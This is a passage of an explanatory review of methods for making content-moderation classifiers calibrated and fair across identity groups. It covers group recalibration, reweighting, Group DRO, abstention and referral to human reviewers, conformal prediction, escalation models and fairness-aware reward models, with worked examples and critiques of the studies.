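*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, describes a tree-based method that takes a list of features, such as age and country, and identifies the miscalibrated groups automatically. On 11 tabular datasets, it reduced the calibration error for a set of specified groups by 54% on average, compared with 51% for Jin and colleagues' method and 16% for isotonic regression. Tax and colleagues divide each group's error by the amount expected from chance, so even a tiny error counts heavily in a very large dataset. This may explain why their results seem to contradict Hansen and colleagues' results on tabular data.

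Meta now uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In live tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling for 24 of 27 models. In a separate evaluation, it improved overall ECE for 86% of 120 models. These results show that the method is practical at scale, but they measure overall performance, not performance for demographic groups.

### Giving small groups more weight in training

Developers can also give small groups more weight in training. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) compared two ways of doing this against ordinary training, which minimises the average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) over all comments. Surana trained DistilBERT on 160,000 comments from Civil Comments, 8% of them toxic, and tested it on another 20,000.

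The first method, reweighting, multiplies the loss on each comment by

$$w = \frac{N}{G\,n_g},$$

with a maximum of 50. Here *N* is the number of comments, *G* is the number of groups and $n_g$ is the size of the comment's group, which is a combination of identity and label, such as "Muslim, toxic". With 20 groups, a comment in a group of 136,000 would have a weight of 0.06, and one in a group of 200 would have a weight of 40.

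The second method, Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), focuses training on the group with the highest loss. After each batch of comments, it multiplies each group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $L_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$, here 0.001, controls how fast the weights change. If one group's loss stays 0.5 above another's for 1,000 batches, its relative weight grows by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.6.

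| | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall ECE | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.134 |
| ECE, comments with no identity mentioned | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Calibration gap, white people | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Calibration gap, Black people | 0.085 | 0.230 | 0.027 |
| Calibration gap, Jewish people | 0.134 | 0.160 | 0.011 |
| Calibration gap, women | 0.029 | 0.069 | 0.007 |

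After ordinary training, the model looked almost perfectly calibrated overall, but all eight identity groups had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the background comments, which mention no identity. The gaps ranged from 0.029 to 0.134, and reweighting widened every one. Group DRO removed any clear difference between groups, but only by making calibration poor for identity and background comments alike.

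Both methods did improve the ranking of harmless comments. After ordinary training, a toxic background comment had a 78% chance of scoring higher than a harmless comment mentioning white people. This rose to 88% with reweighting and 87% with Group DRO. But the chance that a toxic comment mentioning white people would score higher than a harmless background comment fell from 95% to 83% with reweighting and 86% with Group DRO.

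#### How much of the gap is chance?

The gaps after ordinary training are weaker evidence than they look. The identity groups have between 83 and 566 test comments each, compared with 18,217 in the background, and ECE is biased upward in small samples. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, random variation will push accuracy above or below confidence in each bin. ECE counts both as error, so they don't cancel out. For a perfectly calibrated model, the expected value is roughly

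$$0.8\sum_b \frac{\sqrt{n_b\,p_b(1-p_b)}}{n},$$

where *n* is the number of comments, $n_b$ is the number in bin *b* and $p_b$ is their average score. The last column below applies this formula to Surana's 15 bins. It assumes that half of each group's scores are in the lowest bin and that the rest are spread evenly over the others.

| Comments mentioning | Number | Reported ECE | ECE expected from chance |
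|---|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 83 | 0.144 | 0.10 |
| Gay or lesbian people | 129 | 0.096 | 0.08 |
| Black people | 146 | 0.095 | 0.08 |
| Muslims | 247 | 0.071 | 0.06 |
| White people | 276 | 0.087 | 0.06 |
| Women | 566 | 0.039 | 0.04 |
| No identity | 18,217 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Under this assumption, chance could produce most of the reported gaps. The true effect of chance depends on how the scores are spread, and would be about 30% smaller if 80% of the scores fell in the lowest bin. Some of the gaps may well be real, particularly for white people.

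Surana's confidence intervals exclude zero for every group, but they don't solve this problem. Surana calculated them by repeatedly resampling the test comments, which adds random variation and pushes ECE up further. The interval for Black people runs from 0.077 to 0.180, and the reported gap of 0.085 is near the lower end, as one would expect from this bias. A fairer test would compare each group with random background samples of the same size. Dividing the error by its expected sampling noise, as Tax and colleagues do, would also work.

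Hansen and colleagues' results with the same model and a larger dataset also suggest a smaller gap. Their worst group had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.065, which was 0.044 above the overall ECE. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so Surana's description of the model as overconfident about identity groups is an interpretation.

Other results in the study are too large to be chance. The error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher on comments mentioning white people than on background comments, and error rates don't have ECE's upward bias. The gaps of 0.23 after reweighting are also well above what chance would produce. The study therefore has stronger evidence of biased errors and the side effects of reweighting than of hidden miscalibration after ordinary training.

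#### Harmless comments with very high scores

Reweighting and Group DRO both gave some harmless comments extremely high toxicity scores. One comment, "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", scored 0.68 after ordinary training, 0.99 after reweighting and 0.98 after Group DRO.

| Harmless comments mentioning | Score above | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
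| White people | 0.90 | 0.5% | 10.4% | 9.3% |
| White people | 0.99 | 0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Muslims | 0.99 | 0% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 0.99 | 0% | 4.3% | 2.1% |

The figures for 0.99 come from only two to seven comments per group. The evidence is stronger at 0.90, where the percentages for white people correspond to about one comment after ordinary training, 19 after reweighting and 17 after Group DRO. A platform with a removal cut-off of 0.90 would delete far more of these harmless comments after either fairness method, even though both methods improved the ranking.

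Reweighting can distort scores in two ways. First, it gives toxic and harmless comments about a group equal total weight, apart from the effect of the cap, so the model learns to score those comments as if half of them were toxic. That should raise scores in general, but the average score of harmless comments mentioning white people fell from 0.214 to 0.129. Second, the model can memorise patterns in a few comments with very large weights and become overconfident, which may be the reason for the few very high scores instead.

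The Group DRO results may be weak evidence of how the method performs when it works properly. Surana reduced η from 0.01 to 0.001 to stabilise training, but background comments still had 83% of the group weight, so training put little emphasis on the worst-off group. The reported numbers are also not quite consistent. If the bins are the same, overall ECE can't be higher than the weighted average of the separate groups' ECEs. With a background ECE of 0.118, an overall ECE of 0.134 would require an average of about 0.30 for the remaining comments, but the eight groups' ECEs range from 0.10 to 0.15.

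#### Fixes after training

Surana then tried three corrections on the trained models. Temperature scaling did nothing, because the best temperature was 1.0 for all three models. That is plausible for the ordinary model, which was already well calibrated overall. For Group DRO, it suggests that the scores were shifted in one direction rather than too extreme. Platt scaling or isotonic regression might have corrected such a shift, but Surana did not test them.

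Separate cut-offs for each group also failed. Using a separate set of comments, Surana chose the cut-off for each identity that brought its error rate as close as possible to the background's. On the test set, the gap for white people fell from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points, while the gap for Muslims grew from 9.3 to 11.2. A cut-off can't separate harmless comments from toxic ones with the same scores. The separate set was only as large as the test set, so the cut-off for Muslims probably depended on a few hundred comments and could easily fit chance patterns.

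The third correction was abstention, which withholds the model's least confident decisions. It reduced the ordinary model's errors sharply overall but much less for comments mentioning white people.

| Coverage | Overall error rate | Extra error, white people | Extra error, Muslims | Extra error, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.35% | 19.9 points | 9.3 points | 3.6 points |
| 90% | 2.41% | 13.1 points | 2.2 points | 2.0 points |
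| 80% | 1.26% | 13.5 points | 0.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 70% | 0.75% | 11.4 points | 3.7 points | 0.1 points |

Surana reports that the error rate on comments mentioning white people stayed at 14% or more at every level of coverage for all three training methods, though the table implies about 12% for the ordinary model at 70% coverage. Either way, abstention missed many errors because the models made them with high confidence. With Group DRO, the overall error rate rose as the model withheld more decisions, so using its confidence to choose which comments to send to a reviewer was worse than choosing at random.

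Abstention nearly closed the gap for women here, but may not do so for the newer models Wang and Song tested, whose confidence in their errors did not differ systematically by target group.

DistilBERT is an old design and much smaller than the language models that platforms now use. It is also unusually well calibrated overall, since Hu's general-purpose models had overall ECEs of at least 0.13. But newer models can be less well calibrated for some groups too. *Calibrated?* (2026) added harmless mentions of sexual orientation and religion to medical questions, and calibration got worse for most models. Even the most robust model, GPT-5.1, was significantly less well calibrated with a cue for homosexuality, although its calibration improved with a cue for Catholicism. A larger model therefore won't necessarily remove the problem, but Surana's exact figures are a poor guide to how large the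 problem is in a current system.

### What a group correction requires

A group correction works only if the platform knows which group a post belongs to. Crowdworkers supplied that information for Civil Comments, but a live system needs another model to detect mentions of each group, and that model will also make mistakes. Someone also has to choose the groups. Hansen and colleagues point out that one can nearly always find a group for which an imperfect model is miscalibrated, such as the posts it gets wrong. MCGrad needs only a list of features, but someone still has to choose them.

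The platform also needs enough labelled posts. Estimating the true violation rate for one group and score range to within five percentage points takes up to about 400 labels. If a group accounts for 0.5% of posts, and 5% of its posts fall in that range, a random sample would need 1.6 million posts to include 400 of them. A platform can avoid most of this labelling by choosing posts by group and score first, but it would need to do so for every combination of group and score range it wants to correct. Hansen and colleagues left out groups smaller than 0.5% of a dataset because the algorithms tend to overfit on them.

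*Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) describes methods that need less labelled data. One of them needs only a sample of confirmed violations, a sample of unlabelled posts and the overall violation rate. For example, suppose 2% of all posts break the rules, and 5% of confirmed violations are posts about Muslims that the model scores around 0.9. These violations make up 0.1% of all posts. If 0.2% of all posts are about Muslims and score around 0.9, half of those posts break the rules, and the model is overconfident by about 0.4.

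This calculation assumes that the confirmed violations are a fair sample of all violations. But a platform may have confirmed mostly the violations that its current model caught. If that model tends to miss hatred against women, the estimated violation rate for posts about women will be too low, and the correction could lower those posts' scores further.

Li and colleagues found a way to recalibrate a language model for a new topic without labels from that topic. They trained a second model on many mixtures of labelled topics to predict, from 20 unlabelled examples, how precise the language model would be at each confidence level. They tested the method on exam questions with PaLM 2, a Google language model, and set a target of 90% precision. The predicted confidence cut-offs met the target for 85% of new mixtures, compared with 64% for a cut-off based on the pooled data. The topics were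 academic subjects, so the method still needs testing on posts about different communities.

Labels from other platforms may not help much. Surana tested the ordinary model on HateXplain, a set of social media posts, without further training. The chance that it would score a positive example above a negative one fell from 94% to 56%, barely better than guessing. Part of the fall reflects a different definition of a positive example, since HateXplain counted only posts labelled as hate speech. Still, a platform that fitted its corrections to news comments would have little reason to trust them on its own posts.

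A platform may need legal permission to use data about people's race, religion or sexual orientation, and the rules vary between countries. Correcting scores according to the groups a post mentions is probably less sensitive than recording or guessing which groups its author belongs to. But a correction based only on the text would give a post containing a slur the same score whether a member of the group was reclaiming the word or someone was using it to attack the group.

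## Abstention and referral to human reviewers

A platform can let its model decide only the posts it is most confident about and refer the rest to people, which researchers call selective classification. The platform ranks posts by the model's confidence, lets the model decide the top share, and measures the error rate among those decisions. Repeating this for different shares gives a curve of error against coverage, the share of posts the model decides. If low confidence is a good sign of error, the error rate falls as coverage falls.

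The overall curve can hide a group that gains much less. In this invented example, the platform refers the least confident 20% of posts.

| | Posts about A | Posts about B | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Errors if the model decides everything | 100 (10%) | 60 (30%) | 160 (13%) |
| Posts the model decides at 80% coverage | 800 | 160 | 960 |
| Errors among those | 16 (2%) | 48 (30%) | 64 (7%) |

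The least confident fifth of posts about A contains 84 of the 100 errors. For B, it contains 12 of the 60, as many as a random fifth would be expected to contain. Abstaining on these posts halves the overall error rate, but B's rate goes from three times A's to 15 times A's. People who post about B still benefit slightly if reviewers correct those 12 errors instead of accepting the model's labels.

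### When abstention widens the gap

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text on which models tend to learn shortcuts. It compared groups for which the shortcut works with groups for which it fails. As the models abstained more often, average accuracy on the cases they still answered rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-performing group often rose little or fell.

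On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving the share of examples the model answered cut the worst group's error rate from 35% to 25% and the next-worst group's from 23% to 5%. On CelebA, where the model predicts hair colour from photos, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On Civil Comments, the worst group's accuracy rose at some levels of abstention and fell at others. Surana later found, similarly, that abstention helped less for comments mentioning white people.

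To explain this, Jones and colleagues give each decision a margin, which is the model's confidence if the decision is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence as half the log odds, so a 50–50 guess has a margin of zero. If the model decides only when its confidence is at least τ, the margins that remain are those above τ and those below −τ. With *F*(*x*) for the share of margins below *x*,

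$$\text{accuracy}(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{1-F(\tau)+F(-\tau)}.$$

They prove that raising τ increases a group's accuracy if that accuracy is above 50% at full coverage, and reduces it if it is below 50%. The proof assumes that the margins are symmetric around their average and meet a technical condition, both of which are true of bell curves. The table applies the formula to three bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, using τ = 1.

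| Average margin | Error rate at full coverage | Error rate after abstention | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 16% | 4% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |

Abstention cuts the error rate by nearly three quarters for the most accurate group but by only a fifth for the middle one, so it widens the relative gap between them even though both benefit. The error rate rises for a group with accuracy below 50% because most of the model's confident decisions about that group are wrong. Shortcuts such as treating the word "gay" as a sign of abuse can push a group's accuracy that low.

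Jones and colleagues also compared the models with a benchmark that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but spreads them over the groups at random. In the invented example, B's error rate under the benchmark would be about 17% instead of 30%. The real models did worse than the benchmark on the worst group. If a group has three times the error rate of the others, a model can match the benchmark at every threshold only if the share of posts on which it is close to 50–50 is also at least three times as high in that group (assuming that accuracy is above 50% for both). A model whose confidence varies little between groups can't meet that condition.

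Group DRO, the remedy they tested, made accuracy more equal across groups at full coverage, and abstention then improved the worst group's accuracy on all five datasets. Surana's less successful attempt suggests that the benefit depends on how well the training works.

### Setting the cut-off with a guarantee

Conformal prediction uses labelled posts to choose the cut-off for referral, and it comes with a guarantee. A simple version for two labels has four steps:

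1. Take 999 labelled posts that the model did not train on. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label, so a mistake made with 0.97 confidence scores 0.97.
2. For a 90% guarantee, find the 900th smallest score. Say it is 0.70.
3. For each new post, list every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 0.30.
4. Let the model decide if the list contains one label, and refer the post if it contains both.

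With these numbers, the platform refers every post on which the model's confidence is 0.70 or lower. If new posts resemble the labelled ones, the list will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. The target has to be higher than the model's accuracy, or no list will contain both labels.

The 90% guarantee covers all posts, including those referred to reviewers, so the share of automatic decisions that are right can be lower. A list with both labels always contains the correct one, which means that all the failures fall on the posts that the model decides. If the platform refers 30 posts out of 100 and the lists fail for 10, the model gets 10 of its 70 decisions wrong, or 14%.

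The guarantee can also fail badly for one group even when it holds on average. Suppose 90% of posts are comparison posts and 10% are about a minority. If the lists contain the correct label for 92% of the comparison posts and 72% of the posts about the minority, the average is exactly 90%.

A platform can fix this by carrying out the steps separately for each group. Suppose the model gets 28% of posts about the minority wrong, always with 0.97 confidence. The 90% point of that group's scores is then 0.97, the cut-off for listing a label falls to 0.03, and the platform refers every post about the group on which the model's confidence is 0.97 or lower. The platform can catch these confident errors because they showed up in the labelled posts. But people would have to review nearly everything about that group, and its members might wait longer for decisions. Like other group corrections, this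 requires enough labelled posts about the group. With only 99, the true rate could easily be 87% instead of 90%.

Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, applied conformal prediction to moderation. They trained DistilBERT on Civil Comments posts with at least ten annotators each, to predict both whether a comment was toxic and how much the annotators disagreed. If *a* is the share of annotators who called the comment toxic, disagreement is

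$$d = 1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|.$$

A six-to-four split among ten annotators gives a disagreement score of 0.8, and a nine-to-one split gives 0.2. The system refers a comment if both labels are on its list, or if the top of its predicted range for disagreement exceeds a limit that moderators choose.

With a 90% target, the model would have misclassified about 41% of the comments referred for uncertainty. The other referrals would have taken up reviewers' time with comments it had right. Setting separate cut-offs for toxic and non-toxic comments, which extends the guarantee to each label, lowered that share to about 36%. Training the model to predict disagreement raised the share by at most about one percentage point.

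Predicted disagreement was not very selective either, since the versions set to catch 85% of ambiguous comments also flagged more than half of the others. Villate-Castillo and colleagues did not test the guarantee for separate identity groups. The comments they used were unusually contentious, with 39% toxic, so referral rates on an ordinary platform could be quite different.

### Disagreement among annotators

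In *Crowd-Calibrator*, Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to imitate individual annotators who had each labelled more than 2,000 posts, then combined the networks' predictions to estimate how a crowd would vote. The system abstains when the model's probabilities are too far from the crowd estimate. If the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.97 and the crowd estimate is 0.60, the distance is 0.37 on one of the measures they tried. Adding a penalty for the model's uncertainty lets the system also abstain when both are near 50–50.

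This rule can catch a confident error if the annotators that the networks imitate would have disagreed with each other or with the model. But the networks use the hate-speech model's internal representation of the post, so they may miss the same things it does. They will also copy any bias the annotators share.

Khurana and colleagues measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, for which higher is better. On test data similar to the training data, their method scored 0.929 and ordinary confidence scored 0.930. On HateCheck, a set of statements designed to expose weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers, their method scored 0.726 and ordinary confidence scored 0.570. The gains were smaller on two other unfamiliar datasets. They reported results with whichever set of annotators worked best on each dataset, so a platform that had to choose its annotators in advance might gain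 less.

Later work has found that disagreement is a useful but incomplete sign of error. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets. The models were generally less certain about posts that divided annotators, although Yadav found almost no such link in a commercial moderation model. But when a model chose a label that no annotator had chosen, the larger models were more confident than the smaller ones. Some of those labels may have been close to one that an annotator had chosen, since the datasets used scales of four or five points. Still, a rule that refers only posts the model is uncertain about would miss many of these answers. Lai and colleagues suggest sending such cases to the reviewers whose judgement the model is least likely to reproduce, but they did not test this.

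Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, trained three versions of BERT, an older language model, on HateXplain, a dataset with three annotators per post. The version trained on majority labels correctly classified 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 58% of those on which they disagreed. On posts that annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive", its average confidence in its mistakes was 0.71. A version with a separate output for each annotator averaged 0.50, and Muhumuza and colleagues propose sending posts to human reviewers when this version's confidence is low.

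That version was less confident but also less accurate. On disputed posts with the majority label "offensive", it was right 25% of the time, compared with 45% for the version trained on majority labels. Lower confidence in mistakes helps referral only if the model stays more confident when it is right, and we can't tell whether it does by comparing mistakes alone.

A platform can also use disagreement between the model and a reviewer to decide which items need more review. In one design in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), a model and a person rate the same item. If they disagree and the model is confident enough, more people review the item and the majority decides. In these disagreements, high model confidence leads to more human review instead of less, but every item needs at least one reviewer.

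### Learning when to escalate

An operator can also train a second model to predict when the first one is wrong. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) had language models answer each moderation question with "yes", "no", "not enough evidence" or "the policy is unclear". They recorded the token probabilities, the model's stated confidence and whether it had chosen one of the two inconclusive answers. They then trained a simple regression on labelled examples to estimate from these signals the chance that the answer was right. The platform can also use the inconclusive answers to decide whether to find a senior reviewer or rewrite the policy.

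The platform then has to decide how much doubt justifies a review. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so if reviewers are always right, a review is worth its cost only when the chance of an error is above 64%. They based the cost of an error on the customers a business would lose, so a wrongful removal that harms a small group but drives away few customers would be assigned a low cost.

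The table shows gpt-4o-mini's results on about 900 decisions from OpenAI's moderation dataset, 150 of which were wrong. The numbers of errors caught are estimates based on the reported scores.

| | Always trust the model | Refer when the top two probabilities are close | Escalation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions referred | 0 | 331 | 148 |
| Errors caught | 0 | about 117 | about 105 |
| Reported cost | $127 | $132 | $38 |
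| Cost if an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.64 | 150 | 245 | 140 |

The escalation model caught slightly fewer errors than the simpler rule; its advantage came from avoiding needless reviews. The reported saving is too large because the cost formula credits each caught error twice, first by no longer counting it as missed and then by subtracting the cost of an error again. Crediting each caught error only once, as in the last row, gives a saving of about 7% compared with never asking a person. The saving compared with the simpler rule is still large, at about 43%.

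Results were less consistent on a set of 1,500 videos in 12 languages. The escalation model lowered the reported cost for gpt-4o to $29, compared with $40 for the best simple rule, but it did not beat the best simple rule for Qwen3-14B or Llama. Bachar and colleagues also found that asking models to reason step by step raised their confidence and worsened their calibration, so they left step-by-step reasoning out.

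The escalation model may learn from labelled errors that some confident answers are unreliable. But it receives only the first model's outputs, not the post, so like recalibration it can't separate a harmless post from an attack when those outputs are the same. Bachar and colleagues did not report results by group, so we can't tell whether this affects some groups more than others.

### When the verdict depends on the group named

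Most of these rules tend to miss errors that the model makes with high confidence. The coming-out post flagged at 97% would not reach a human reviewer under an ordinary confidence cut-off, a conformal rule fitted to all posts together, or, probably, an escalation model.

*When to Invoke* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents FairToT, a method that replaces the group named in a sentence with other groups and treats a change in the score as a warning sign. In one example, a sentence about IQ scored between 0.92 and 0.95 when it named Black people, Jews or Muslims, and 0.01 when it named white people. The model was very confident each time, so a confidence cut-off would not have referred any of the four versions to a human reviewer.

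FairToT combines two quantities into a risk score:

$$R = 0.5\times\frac{\min(V,\,0.25)}{0.25} + 0.5\,G.$$

*V* is the variance of the scores across groups for one sentence, and *G* measures how much the scores for each group vary from sentence to sentence, relative to a version that names no group. If *R* is at least 0.35, the language model assesses the sentence again, with instructions to judge its meaning and ignore the group.

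The trigger for a second assessment is less selective than it looks. In a worked case with five sentences, Ren and colleagues calculate *G* with a formula that differs from the original definition and get 0.86. Half of that is above the 0.35 threshold, so all five sentences get a second assessment regardless of their own scores. Under the original definition, *G* would be 0.097 and only the sentence about IQ would qualify.

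The second assessment reduced the average variance in that case from 0.105 to 0.000069. But the prompt requires scores within 0.02 of each other, with offsets of −0.01, 0 and +0.01 added in turn. Four otherwise equal scores with those offsets have a variance of 0.000069, so the result shows only that the model followed the instruction. Ren and colleagues tested only hateful sentences and did not measure accuracy, so a model that gave every version a score of about 0.10 would look just as fair while missing all the hate.

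The trigger could be more useful if it sent posts to human reviewers. A rule that refers any post whose verdict changes when the group it targets is swapped would catch all 30 hateful statements that Hy4 missed about women but recognised about another group, however confident the model was. The rule would need several model calls for each post.

Such a rule would still miss errors that are the same for every group, such as MiniMax's false flags on people who quote hate speech to challenge it. It also needs a group name that can be replaced without changing the meaning. One of Ren and colleagues' examples is a claim about Islamic doctrine and hatred of Jews, which makes little sense with other groups in it. The coming-out post names no group, and a reclaimed slur often has no equivalent for another group.

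## Rewards designed for fairness

Abstention sends people some of the cases that a biased model would get wrong, but it doesn't fix the model's errors. Developers can try to reduce those errors with a fairness-aware reward, which penalises biased reasoning or unequal treatment of groups. They can use the reward to train a model or to choose among several answers from a finished one. In both cases, the scores often come from a reward model, which can have group biases of its own.

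### Group bias in reward models

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, tested eight reward models on the abstracts of 16,000 scientific papers, 2,000 from each of eight fields. Each model scored the real abstract as if it were an answer to the request "write an abstract for a paper with this title". Song and colleagues assumed that expert abstracts are equally good in every field, so a fair model should give each field the same average score, but none of the models did. The largest gap between two fields' average scores, as a percentage of the model's overall average, ranged from 9.78% for ArmoRM-Llama3-8B to 262.89% for tulu-v2.5-13b.

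These percentages are hard to interpret. Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, so adding 8 to every score would not change which answer wins. But it would lower the measure from 100% to 20% for two fields that average 1 and 3. The study also compares groups such as physicists and economists, which moderation rules do not usually protect. Its finding that reward models score some subjects higher than others is therefore only weak evidence of bias by race or religion.

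*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) covered more relevant groups, auditing reward models across nine sensitive attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity. It found significant differences both in how well the scores matched each group's preferences and in which groups' answers the models favoured. One likely cause is that the people who label preference data are not a representative sample. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) lists cases in which a reward model changed its choice between two answers when the dialect changed to African American Language. In one example, "respect" became "respeck" in a sentence about equality.

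A bias in the scores matters for training if it affects the choice between answers to the same prompt. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a popular training method, the model writes several answers to each prompt and a reward model or answer key scores them. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The size of the push on answer *i* depends on its advantage,

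$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If a reward model scores every answer about economics two points lower, the subtraction removes the penalty, so it has no effect on GRPO training. But if a reward model scores "remove" above "keep" for a harmless comment about Muslims, and "keep" above "remove" for the same comment about Christians, GRPO would train the language model to treat the two comments differently.

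In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made answers better overall but widened the differences in quality between demographic groups. The Skywork reward model they used gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. This bias was stronger for answers that the language model had written for those prompts, so GRPO's subtraction doesn't fully remove it.

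Their remedy compares pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They built about 2,500 pairs and marked the ones where the difference should not affect the answer. A simple version pushes the two prompts' average rewards closer together. Suppose the average reward is 0.8 for answers to the man's prompt and 0.6 for answers to the woman's. With the correction at full strength, an answer to the man's prompt that scores 1.0 loses 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and an answer to the woman's prompt that scores 0.8 gains 0.04. The gap can therefore close partly because the man gets worse answers.

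The gap might also come from the reward model rather than the answers. To rule this out, another version rewrites the man's answers to refer to a woman, scores both sets under the woman's prompt, then repeats this in the other direction. Demir and colleagues report smaller differences between groups with no loss of overall quality. A moderation model could be trained on pairs of posts in the same way, but it would also need a reward for correct decisions, because flagging both versions of a harmless post is consistent but wrong.

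*Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, by Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), uses "fairness" in a different sense, to mean that rewards are spread evenly across types of data.

### Scoring the reasoning

In *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that scores a language model's reasoning without changing the language model. Of the fairness-aware rewards in this section, theirs was tested most directly on moderation.

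1. They had four Llama models reason through 4,395 questions from BBQ, a test that often gives too little information to answer and tempts the model to fall back on a stereotype. This produced 255,000 reasoning steps.
2. GPT-4o-mini labelled 201,500 of the steps "unbiased" and 53,500 "biased".
3. Hall and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, to predict these labels. This is the Fairness Reward Model.
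4. For a new decision, a language model writes 32 separate chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The Fairness Reward Model gives every step a score between 0 and 1, and the average over a chain's steps is the chain's score.
5. The chains vote on the answer, and chains with higher scores get more weight.

If *s* is the score for a step and *y* is 1 for an "unbiased" label and 0 for a "biased" one, the training loss is

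$$-\bigl[\,y\ln s + (1-y)\ln(1-s)\,\bigr].$$

Like the pretraining penalty, this is lowest when *s* equals the true rate. A score of 0.70 should therefore mean that GPT-4o-mini would call about 70% of such steps unbiased, whether or not a person would agree.

In the vote, a chain with score *r* gets a weight proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where the temperature τ controls how much the score counts. One of Hall and colleagues' examples concerns a 21-year-old Black defendant in the COMPAS data. The first chain treats race as neutral, points to the lack of prior charges and answers "low risk". Its steps score 0.97, 0.94, 0.90 and 0.92, an average of 0.931. The second chain says that the defendant belongs to a group with higher reoffending rates and answers "high risk". Its steps score 0.41, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.60, an average of 0.699. At τ = 0.2, the ratio of the weights is

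$$e^{(0.931-0.699)/0.2} = e^{1.16} \approx 3.2.$$

If each of the 32 chains resembled one of these two, eight of the first kind would outvote 24 of the second. The ratio would be only 1.3 to 1 at τ = 0.8 and more than a billion to one at τ = 0.01, where the highest-scoring chain would practically determine the result.

The vote can't help when every chain reaches the same wrong answer. A model that flags the coming-out post in all 32 chains will still flag it after any reweighting. The method is therefore least able to fix confident errors, meaning those on which the chains agree, and works best when the chains disagree.

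#### Results on moderation

To test moderation, Hall and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B decide whether to keep or remove comments from the Civil Comments dataset. They measured the departure from equalized odds as the gap in true-positive rates plus the gap in false-positive rates, so the worst possible value is 200 percentage points. With a single chain of reasoning, this sum was above 60 points between comments mentioning Christians and comments mentioning Muslims. An ordinary majority vote over 32 chains made it slightly worse. If most chains share a bias, a majority vote produces the biased answer more consistently than a single chain does.

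The Fairness Reward Model cut the gap by more than ten points and raised accuracy by about four. It also narrowed the gap for sexual orientation, again with higher accuracy. Telling the model in the prompt to be fair narrowed some gaps but substantially reduced accuracy. Encouragingly, a reward model trained on BBQ questions improved decisions about real comments. But the religion gap remained very large. A gap that sums to 50 points could mean, for example, that a model wrongly removes 25 percentage points more of the harmless comments about one religion than about another, and catches 25 points more of the toxic ones.

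Scoring each step seems to have helped. When Hall and colleagues instead trained a reward model to give one score to a whole chain, the gaps on Civil Comments were more than ten points wider than with the step-by-step version. Making the vote stricter by lowering τ from 0.8 to 0.2 narrowed the gaps in all three of their tasks, but lowering it to 0.01 brought no further improvement on Civil Comments.

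#### Where the scores go wrong

GPT-4o-mini's labels are the weakest part of the method. Three of the researchers each labelled 100 steps by hand. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them 75% of the time, and they agreed with one another 88% of the time. Hall and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but most steps are unbiased, so two labellers would often agree by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.23 with the human labellers, who averaged 0.61 with one another.

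GPT-4o-mini sometimes labelled a step "biased" merely because it named a group, even when it only repeated facts from the question. This could cause problems in moderation, where a fair decision may depend on the group. For example, the step "the writer is a gay man describing his own life, so this is not an attack" names a group for a good reason. If the Fairness Reward Model has learned to score such steps lower, it could give more weight to a chain that leaves out who wrote the post.

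The Fairness Reward Model can also miss bias that sounds neutral. In Wang and Song's tests, Hy4 classified a hateful remark about women as personal dislike, and its explanation contained no stereotype. The bias is visible only when that explanation is compared with the one Hy4 gave for the same remark about trans people. The Fairness Reward Model scores one chain of reasoning at a time, so it can't make that comparison. Hall and colleagues expect it to be weaker on subtle biases, including those visible only in statistical patterns.

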